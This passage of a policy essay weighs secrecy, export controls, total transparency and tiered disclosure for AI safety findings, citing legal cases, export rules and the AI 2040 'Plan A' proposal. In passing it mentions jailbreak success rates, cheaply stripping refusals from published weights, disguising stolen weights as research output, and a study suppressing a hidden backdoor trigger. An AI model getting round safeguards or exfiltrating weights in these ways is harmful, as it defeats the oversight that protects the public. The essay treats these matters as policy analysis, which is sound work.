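Nuclear secrecy is the usual model for these proposals. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Under the scheme they examine, researchers could publish restricted findings only after the government declassified them. They note that nine countries have nuclear weapons while no terrorist group is publicly known to have one, and suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. This is weak evidence that secrecy works, because a group with a complete bomb design would still need enriched uranium or plutonium. Withholding a method could hinder Chinese developers more than withholding a bomb design hinders terrorists, because the developers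 already have chips, though fewer than they want.

### Who can classify research

The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 lets the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate classify information. They can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. This excludes a method that a company invents with its own money on its own computers. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

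The government can still impose secrecy on private research if the company cooperates, for example by funding the work under a contract that requires it. Researchers who sign such agreements have a weak claim to publish later. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. A voluntary channel is therefore legally secure, but the company decides what goes into it.

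The U.S. Atomic Energy Act restricts all information on certain nuclear subjects, including the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who wrote down a new bomb design at home would create restricted information before any official had seen it.

An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act would need a subject that legislators could define. "Methods that make AI systems more capable" would cover much of computer science, including material that universities teach. "Methods for defeating safeguards against weapons assistance" is much narrower and might work, but it would leave out the honesty method. The Act therefore seems a better model for findings about attacks than for capability spillover.

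Mark and Scher conclude that no agency could set up such a scheme under existing law. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress for rules of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher also doubt that the Defense Production Act would provide enough authority, because it lets presidents secure supplies for national defence and contains little about restricting information.

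Even with a new law, the normal process for writing rules is slow. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 180 days, and review of the final version another 90. Together these can take seven months to a year, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule and answering comments. That could be longer than the American lead the rule was supposed to protect. Congress could shorten the process, and rules on military or foreign affairs can skip public comment.

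Enforcement is also awkward because prosecutors may have to reveal more of a secret in court to prove that someone leaked it. Mark and Scher report that officials often handle leaks administratively instead.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research, but only through the patent system. Officials screen new applications and show sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor may claim compensation, and can go to prison for disclosing the invention.

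An AI company can avoid secrecy orders by not applying for a patent. It has no reason to describe the honesty method to the patent office if it wants to keep the method as a trade secret, and it can post a paper if it wants to publish. Secrecy orders would therefore cover only the findings that a company chose to patent, though the government did use them against cryptographers in the 1970s.

### How export controls reach knowledge

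The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export controls. They cover goods, software and "technology", which includes the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A company can export technology by emailing a document abroad or explaining it in a meeting.

A company can export technology without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The company may need a licence for it, depending on the technology and the colleague's country. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or permanent residents.

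In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to add model weights to the list of controlled items. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as in the three state laws, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The rule did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, and it exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the government's reasoning that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The essay argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic.

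The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry would have done little to restrict research findings anyway, since a company could describe a training method without sharing weights.

By then the government had used export controls on AI models in another way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence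 services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that by the end of the month Commerce had authorised the models' release to specific trusted partners.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, with no public comment. The department regularly sends them to chip companies without publishing them, but Just Security described the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

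A similar letter could name the honesty method, and it might have a firmer legal basis than the letter to Anthropic. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt. But giving a foreign company a training recipe is much closer to an ordinary transfer of technology. Export control is therefore the fastest of the legal routes, and the only one the government could use immediately against a private company's unpublished research.

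### What publication does to a control

Export controls generally stop applying once information is public, which leaves a large gap. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that published information needs no licence, with an exception for encryption code. A related exclusion covers the results of "fundamental research" that researchers intend to publish. According to guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, researchers lose this exclusion if they let a sponsor or the government approve their publications, or accept limits on their team's citizenship.

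The exclusion reflects a policy that President Reagan set in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science. National Security Decision Directive 189 said that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. The directive thus favoured keeping research either open or classified, without a large category of unclassified work that scientists could not freely discuss.

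Directive 189 does little to protect frontier developers. It covers research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, not proprietary research, and its classification rule applies to federally funded work. The honesty method is privately funded and has commercial value. Advocates of openness can cite the directive's reasoning, but they can't rely on it to stop the government from controlling a company's secrets.

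If Congress required companies to publish safety findings within 90 days, a company that discovered a method for making AI models more honest would probably still be subject to export rules until it published the method. The company might argue that the exclusion for fundamental research applied because it now intended to publish, but a legal deadline does not turn commercial development into the sort of research that scientists ordinarily share. The argument would be even weaker if the mandate let officials review findings and remove sensitive parts.

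The controls would stop applying on the day of publication. The company could then discuss the published method with anyone, and Commerce could not undo the disclosure. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. A published paper is at least as hard to control, because it is much smaller and easier to copy.

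A mandate would remove a finding from export control only once the finding was published. A federal mandate with no exceptions would make export controls useless for every finding it covered, apart from a delay of up to 90 days. If a state passed the mandate, a valid federal order against publication would override it. Legislators who wanted both a mandate and controls would need to exempt some findings from the mandate.

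The Commerce Department could also change its rules so that some AI findings stayed export-controlled after publication, as some encryption code does. This would make it illegal to send certain people a paper that anyone could already read, which would be hard to enforce and probably hard to defend in court.

China's proposed export controls would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry published the draft on 16 October 2026. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. It also exempts foreign customers who use Chinese models through websites and apps, which is the kind of access that the US Commerce Department cut off in June.

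The Chinese draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could still export technologies on a separate restricted list if they followed the rules. Under a system like this, a developer that wanted to avoid licensing would have a reason to publish early.

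### Constitutional limits

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm to the country or its people.

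The test comes from the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War. Although the history was classified, the government still had to persuade the court that publication would do enough harm to justify blocking it, and it failed.

The government did better in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But a newspaper then published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. According to Mark and Scher, no other case has directly tested secrecy from birth against the First Amendment.

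A ban on publishing the honesty method would almost certainly fail the test. If publication cut the American lead by two weeks, the harm would be gradual and would depend on how China used the time. A ban on publishing the text that makes models help with biological weapons would have a much better chance, particularly if the government could show that the text worked. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown anything like the destructive power of the bomb, and that a court would want hard evidence. The constitutional test therefore supports secrecy more strongly for dangerous instructions than for findings that help a rival compete.

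Courts must also decide whether technical material counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle in a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Federal rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Bernstein sued, and a district court agreed that his code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also sided with him, but did not extend the protection to object code, the version that computers run.

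Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as an expression of ideas. A paper that explained the honesty method in plain English would have a stronger claim to protection than an algorithm, although courts might protect it less because it came from a company.

*Bernstein* is a shaky precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never considered it. The case also concerned academic work. Other courts have since upheld restrictions on nuclear simulation programs and files for printing guns because of what the software does.

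A licensing system would be easier to defend than a ban if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The case for such protections is stronger for research papers, which are clearly speech. The June letter is a poor model because, according to Rozenshtein, it has no standards and rests on disputed technical facts.

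### Practical objections

A classified channel is of little use unless its recipients understand what they receive. Most alignment researchers work for companies, universities or nonprofits, and few have a security clearance. Getting a top-secret clearance can take more than six months and generally requires American citizenship. The government could start with a small group working within the classified framework it adopted for model testing in 2026, but a small group would catch fewer of its own mistakes than a larger one.

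Many of the people who make the discoveries are foreign. Suppose four of the ten researchers who developed the honesty method are on work visas. If the government classified the method, those four would lose access to their own work. Under export controls, the company might need a licence for each of them, and the project could stall while it waited. Rozenshtein warns that controlling weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. In the long run, such controls would also make it harder for American companies to recruit foreign talent, which would weaken the lead the controls are supposed to protect.

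Review would also delay findings that turned out to be harmless. At the pace that scaling01 estimated, the length of tasks that models can handle would double during a four-month review, and a safety method held that long might no longer work on the newer models. Reviewers could move faster if they examined only a narrow category of findings, such as ways to defeat safeguards.

The most serious practical problem is that the honesty method makes AI safer only if developers use it, and government officials do not train frontier models. The government could share a classified method with cleared employees at other companies, but those employees could not explain it to uncleared colleagues or run it on ordinary company computers. A classified warning can be useful because a cleared executive can delay a release without telling the whole staff why, but a training method is much less useful if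 the engineers who train the model are not allowed to know it.

Export controls are better in this respect, because American companies could still share findings with each other's American staff. But the controls would not require sharing, and a company whose model was more capable because of the honesty method would have a commercial reason to keep the method to itself.

Neither classified nor export-controlled sharing would make Chinese models safer, though a failure in one of those models could hurt people in other countries. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026. American officials could use that channel to warn their Chinese counterparts that a common training technique makes models deceptive, but sending them a method for making models honest would give China the advantage that the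 restrictions exist to protect.

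## The case for publishing safety research widely

Supporters of wide publication would let China have the honesty method. They accept that the method would make Chinese models more capable, but think everyone would be safer if every developer used it.

### Accidents that cross borders

Someone in any country could use an AI model to design a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid. The *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China can therefore protect itself by making only its own models safe. It cites US government tests of R1-0528, a 2025 DeepSeek model. Standard tricks for bypassing safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. An attacker who cannot get help from an American model can switch to a Chinese one.

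Helping a rival with safety has a Cold War precedent. American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet launch by accident or by a rogue officer would have killed Americans.

However, the essay recommends far less than wide publication. Under its proposal, the two countries would discuss how to organise safety tests and how to build safeguards outside the model, such as content filters. They would withhold specific tactics for making models misbehave and anything that exposes a model's inner workings. The honesty method is a training recipe, so it would probably stay secret too. Anyone who wants Chinese developers to have it must also argue that dishonest Chinese models are more dangerous than slightly more capable ones.

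Capability spillover helps that argument in one way, by giving developers a commercial reason to adopt some safety methods. A developer might ignore a published method that made its models slower or less willing to help, but the honesty method also makes models better at long tasks. Opponents of a mandate may therefore most want to withhold the safety findings that rivals are most likely to use.

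### More people checking the work

Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. He used to think that openness would make the AI race worse, but he changed his mind and explained why in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that the first company to build AI that matches the best human experts will keep it secret for months. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

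During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, debated them and concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to have arguments with equally high stakes but more speculation and fewer calculations. He estimates that letting outsiders study the models and criticise the company's safety case (its argument that a model is safe) would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

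That range is a guess, and many of the extra readers would know less than the insiders. But they would have less reason to reach conclusions that suit the companies. If the research is secret, the only technical experts who can advise a regulator about the newest models work for the companies it regulates. Publication would let academics check those experts' claims, and competitors would have the knowledge and the motive to point out recklessness.

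Outsiders also need to follow up on things they did not expect. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, a member of METR's staff describes preparing a report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. METR sent the companies questions, each of which needed an obvious connection to that risk, and the companies could redact what they shared. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a detailed description of a company's training process. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked.

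### Access for alignment researchers

The AI Futures Project argues that only a small fraction of the people qualified to do alignment research can see the latest models and experimental results. The rest work at universities, nonprofits or companies with less advanced AI. If a company published a method for training models to be honest, along with its experiments, these researchers could look for signs that the method had taught models to hide their mistakes better.

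A paper would be of limited use to researchers who could not run its experiments on a comparable model. A publication mandate alone would not give them access to one, so Kokotajlo's essay also recommends that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre argue that AI companies endanger national security by deterring independent researchers from exposing flaws. They want Congress to create a legal safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith.

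### Making safety cheaper

Making a model safe may take extra money, computing power or time, which AI researchers call a "safety tax". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares it to the cost of putting seat belts and airbags in a car.

Publication can reduce this cost because only one company has to discover a method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honesty method costs $40 million to discover and $2 million to apply. Ten companies that each discovered it separately would spend $420 million in total. If the first company published it, the total would fall to $60 million. A small developer that could not afford the research might well pay $2 million to apply the result.

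But the company that spent $40 million would have helped nine competitors, and might spend less next time. A mandate can force a company to publish its findings, but cannot easily force it to do the research. This is less of a problem for research that companies need anyway to sell reliable products than for expensive work that mostly benefits the public, which governments might have to fund.

### The argument from computer security

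Computer security experts distrust "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much more easily than it can redesign the whole cipher. Publishing the design also gives friendly experts a chance to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

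Research on anonymous data shows how outsiders can help. In 2006 Netflix released film ratings from about 480,000 customers for a public contest, with numbers in place of their names. Two researchers at the University of Texas showed they could identify some customers by comparing the ratings with reviews on a public website. Other organisations could then see that removing names was not enough to keep people anonymous.

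The same reasoning supports publishing how AI safeguards work. If a filter meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons fails once they learn its rules, its developer should want to know that early. Secrecy might keep researchers from finding and reporting the weakness, while a determined attacker could still find it by trial and error.

The analogy works less well for training methods. People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately and publish after it has had time to release a fix. Once a rival has learned the honesty method, no fix can undo that. The Netflix case has the same limit, since the company could not recall the ratings that people had already downloaded.

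Kerckhoffs also assumed that the design was worth much less than the messages it protected, whereas the honesty method's value is in its design. His principle is therefore a good reason to publish safeguards and their tests, but a weak reason to publish techniques that increase capability.

### How total research transparency would work

The most far-reaching proposal for openness is *AI 2040 Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under the deal, the two governments would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

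*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "total research transparency" as one of the plan's four principles. Companies would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while the data centres that serve customers would stay private.

Companies would do all their frontier research in special data centres, which would sort information into three databases:

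- A sealed database would hold model weights, records of models' internal activity, some of the training data and some technical settings. Nobody could view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- An internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. People on site could read it.
- A public database would record everything that entered or left the data centre.

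Anyone could request material from the internal database, and anything released would also go into the public one. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on partly trained models. A sceptic could test the honesty method on the model it was designed for.

To protect the weights, the data centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for shares of that capacity. Code and research reports are small enough to send out quickly, but the weights are so large that, according to Astral Codex Ten, stealing them over the network would take decades.

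That figure depends on more than the speed limit. A model that took up 10 terabytes, or 10^13 bytes, would need

10^13 / 10^6 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days, if a thief could use the whole connection. It would take about 30 years if the thief could use only 1% of it. Inspectors would therefore have to stop people from disguising weights as research reports. It would help that every outgoing file was public, so that anyone could look for hidden data.

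The weights would still have to reach the data centres that serve customers, which would need a much faster connection. Those data centres could send out only the answers of approved models.

*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic of the plan, supports publishing code but not weights because weights are easier to misuse. It points out that removing a finished model's refusals takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code. Its authors also argued that code and training data are easier to audit than weights. A reader replied that many interpretability techniques need only the weights, and one author acknowledged that most of the training data would be sealed anyway.

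A publication mandate would require someone to decide whether the honesty method counted as a safety finding. Total transparency would avoid this problem because companies would publish nearly all their research, including advances with no safety value.

### Why its authors prefer it

The AI Futures Project compared total transparency with two more secretive versions:

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
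|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the research | Almost anyone | Researchers and auditors on site | Researchers and auditors on site |
| What the public learns | Nearly all methods, code and results | Reports that both governments approve, possibly with redactions | Almost nothing about the research |
| Can researchers leave the site? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | Secret projects can use new methods | A small group must catch every mistake | Everyone outside must trust the people inside |

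All three would let the public use frontier models. The project also considered banning large-scale AI research, which would leave no new methods to publish or protect.

The paper favours total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. Public evidence would help governments choose sensible rules and help everyone else notice bad ones. More methods would leak, and the paper's rough guess is that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would, instead of a seventh under the strictest version. But it argues that probably no one could keep the methods secret for long, since researchers can memorise them. Its main defence against leaks is to restrict which new methods companies develop.

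Supporters of wide publication hope it would weaken the race to develop AI. A company has less reason to pursue a risky new design if its competitors will see it immediately. Published training records would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with hidden loyalties.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Developers everywhere notice, and American regulators object that such a model could acquire dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. The two countries' leaders threaten each other and eventually agree to a ban. The critique supports public knowledge of how AI is trained, but criticizes the deal for having no procedure for settling such disputes.

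The authors concede two drawbacks of publishing everything. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they could not hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose publishing everything.

Readers added that people could use published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous, and that a company might still race to be first even if others could soon copy it. Another reader objected that governments could not reverse the policy once the research was out. The forecasts in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* strengthen that objection. *Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project builds AI better than top human experts before 2040 at around 10%, but the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then at about 50%. If the deal collapses, the plan calls for destroying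 computers built after it took effect, but the published methods would remain available to everyone.

Planned Obsolescence strongly favours total transparency but acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would have to "willingly give up a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". The essay predicts that governments will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

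### Without an agreement with China

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. If China did not agree, Congress could still make American companies publish everything, but Chinese companies could read the results and publish nothing in return.

Total transparency without a deal with China would still have some benefits. Outside scientists could check American research, and American companies would have less reason to race each other for secret methods. But Americans could not inspect Chinese data centres, and no joint rules would limit what either country's companies developed. American companies would keep their advantage in chips but lose most of their advantage in methods. This policy is therefore very hard to defend to anyone who values the American lead. Plan A says that its own proposal could work with less transparency.

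Kokotajlo's earlier essay proposes a more modest version that does not depend on China. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and their safety cases, and let employees criticise those cases in public. He argued that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that Chinese spies would probably learn what was happening anyway. This argument is fairly convincing for publishing a safety case, which may reveal little about how to build the model, but less so for publishing a training recipe, unless spies would have obtained that too.

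By July 2026 Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, whose progress largely depends on American progress. But if that is true, publishing more American methods could speed up Chinese developers. By contrast, three Stanford University research groups (CRFM, RegLab and HAI) argue in a submission that China's progress does not depend on American openness. If they are right, publication would harm the United States less, but slowing American companies would do less to slow China.

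The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a smaller step that also needs no agreement. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that public disclosure would help outside scientists do better alignment and security work. These disclosures would be more like those in the state laws than like published research.

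A mandate limited to safety findings would require more disclosure than these proposals but less than total transparency. American companies could keep advances that only add capability secret, which would protect more of the lead than total transparency would. But legislators would again have to define what counts as a safety finding.

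## The case for deciding finding by finding

A single rule for all safety findings would treat the honesty method the same as a prompt that attackers could use, the day it was published, to get models to help with biological weapons. Supporters of deciding finding by finding would treat the two differently. Most of them favour tiered disclosure, which releases different amounts of a finding to the public, vetted researchers and the government depending on the finding's risk.

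### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with two arguments from computer security, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the real one.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought the critics had borrowed these conclusions without checking that they fitted AI. The paper sets out what determines whether a publication is more helpful to people who want to misuse a technology or to people trying to stop them.

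A publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor "counterfactual possession". Attackers must also be able to use what they read, which may take money and expertise. They can sometimes use defensive knowledge for attacks, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

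The same questions apply to defenders, but defenders also need a solution. Publication helps them more if it leads many people to look for a solution, if a good one exists, and if that solution is cheap to deploy. Software flaws meet these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

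Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like a flaw in physical locks, which is hard to fix even after it is known. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

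The weapons passage is closer to a software flaw, because a company can fix the models it runs on its own computers. That supports keeping the passage secret for the three months developers need to make the fix, then publishing it. But nobody can force a fix onto copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so publication would still carry some risk.

Publication most helps people who can use a finding but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A new idea helps strong developers that had not quite reached it, code helps weaker ones, and weights help those that cannot afford the training. If an American company published a paper on the honesty method but kept the code, a leading Chinese developer could probably write its own. Withholding the code would mainly hinder small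 groups, which opponents of a mandate don't worry about.

The framework deals with deliberate misuse. It leaves out military instability between states and most of the benefits of open science, so it cannot settle the argument about China. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to accidents, with careless developers in place of attackers. The honesty method is an odd case under that extension, because the developers most likely to cause an accident are also the ones who most need the method.

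### Which kinds of research are safer to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whole areas of research for four risks of working with a rival. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

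They rated four areas on each risk:

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

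Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. A method for checking that figure does not show anyone how to train a better model, though designing the method may require details of the chips. Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident, that mostly record what experts in both countries already know.

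Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use for safety work, and a rival could use the same computers to build something dangerous. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk, because testers must draw out a model's best performance to find out the most it can do, and their techniques may then improve ordinary models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

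No rating is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

These ratings are for cooperation, and publication carries different risks. The last column matters much less, because a rival that only reads a paper cannot tamper with anyone's computers. But publication is riskier in that anyone can read a paper, while cooperation lets a government choose its partners.

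A bigger limitation is that the four areas leave out interpretability and methods for training models to behave well, the main subjects of the argument over capability spillover. The ratings are good evidence for publishing work on verification and protocols, but they are not evidence for or against publishing the honesty method.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the information that the British and American AI safety institutes might give their counterparts abroad by whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would advance capabilities or threaten security. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards and incident definitions by default, withhold model weights and algorithmic secrets, and have officials decide case by case on detailed evaluation methods and unfinished safety research. These recommendations broadly agree with the ratings above,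 but Thurnherr also worked on those ratings, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The two papers differ on software for running evaluations. Thurnherr would share it by default. Bucknall and colleagues class it as infrastructure, a riskier category, but note that general testing platforms such as Britain's Inspect probably do not expose sensitive information. Even a fairly narrow category can therefore contain both safe and risky items, which is a reason to judge each item individually.

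Part of a finding may also be publishable when the whole is not. When the United States helped the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons, it shared only basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

### Four designs for partial disclosure

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder with four levels:

- **Public:** the researchers release their code, data, tests and overall results.
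- **Public with redactions:** they remove details that would add to capability or help an attacker, and record why.
- **Controlled access:** vetted outsiders see the sensitive material under agreed terms.
- **Delayed release:** the researchers announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish the plans and results of their trials but not how they make the drugs. A company could use the ladder to give only vetted researchers the recipe for the honesty method, and set a date to reconsider wider release.

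Controlled access could help substantially, because outsiders seem to check alignment research very rarely. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The sample was small and had only one reader, but even the upper end of the statistical range for the share of papers citing such a check was only 28%.

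The less sensitive part of a finding may also be the more useful part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on predicting AI disasters wanted to share general insights widely and keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which were more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

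Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, relies more on confidential reports to the government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law, would require the largest developers to report every quarter on how far AI had taken over their own research. They would disclose, for example, how much computing power AI systems used without supervision and what share of the results a person had checked. A major change would require another report within four business days. The plan models these reports on those that American companies already make to investors, but would keep them secret and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

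The public would get the government's aggregated reports and summaries of each company's disclosures on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI chose these subjects because it considers them less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. Sorting by subject is simple, and it may work for statistics about how a company does its research. It would work badly for findings, because some safety research, such as the honesty method, is also commercially valuable.

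By contrast, the Institute for Progress (IFP) generally favours public disclosure in its recommendations on automated AI research, with some especially sensitive information going only to the US government. It thinks leading Chinese developers probably already know most of the general technical facts, such as how performance improves with more training, so publishing them would change little. This is Shevlane and Dafoe's point about counterfactual possession. IFP makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

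However, IFP does not want a law requiring companies to publish this science. It hopes that employees and industry bodies will revive the publishing habits of 2020, when OpenAI described in detail how it had trained GPT-3. The legal duties it proposes would cover only risk management and subjects such as incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. The company with the honesty method would still decide for itself whether to publish, and a competitor that published nothing would face no penalty.

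*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving outsiders a small model to experiment on. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to release an "analog" within three months, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (learned numbers) as the full model. The company would train the analog on the same data and then distil the large model into it, and anyone could download the weights. The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

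The proposal depends on small models being good stand-ins for large ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into several models. They found a pattern of internal activity that suppressed the behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated the pattern for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The translated pattern reduced how often the trigger worked in the larger models from almost every time to less than 5% of the time.

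That is encouraging, but the largest jump in size in the experiments of this kind that Upadhyay and colleagues describe was about eightfold, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. They accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models, in which case a reassuring result from the analog could be misleading.

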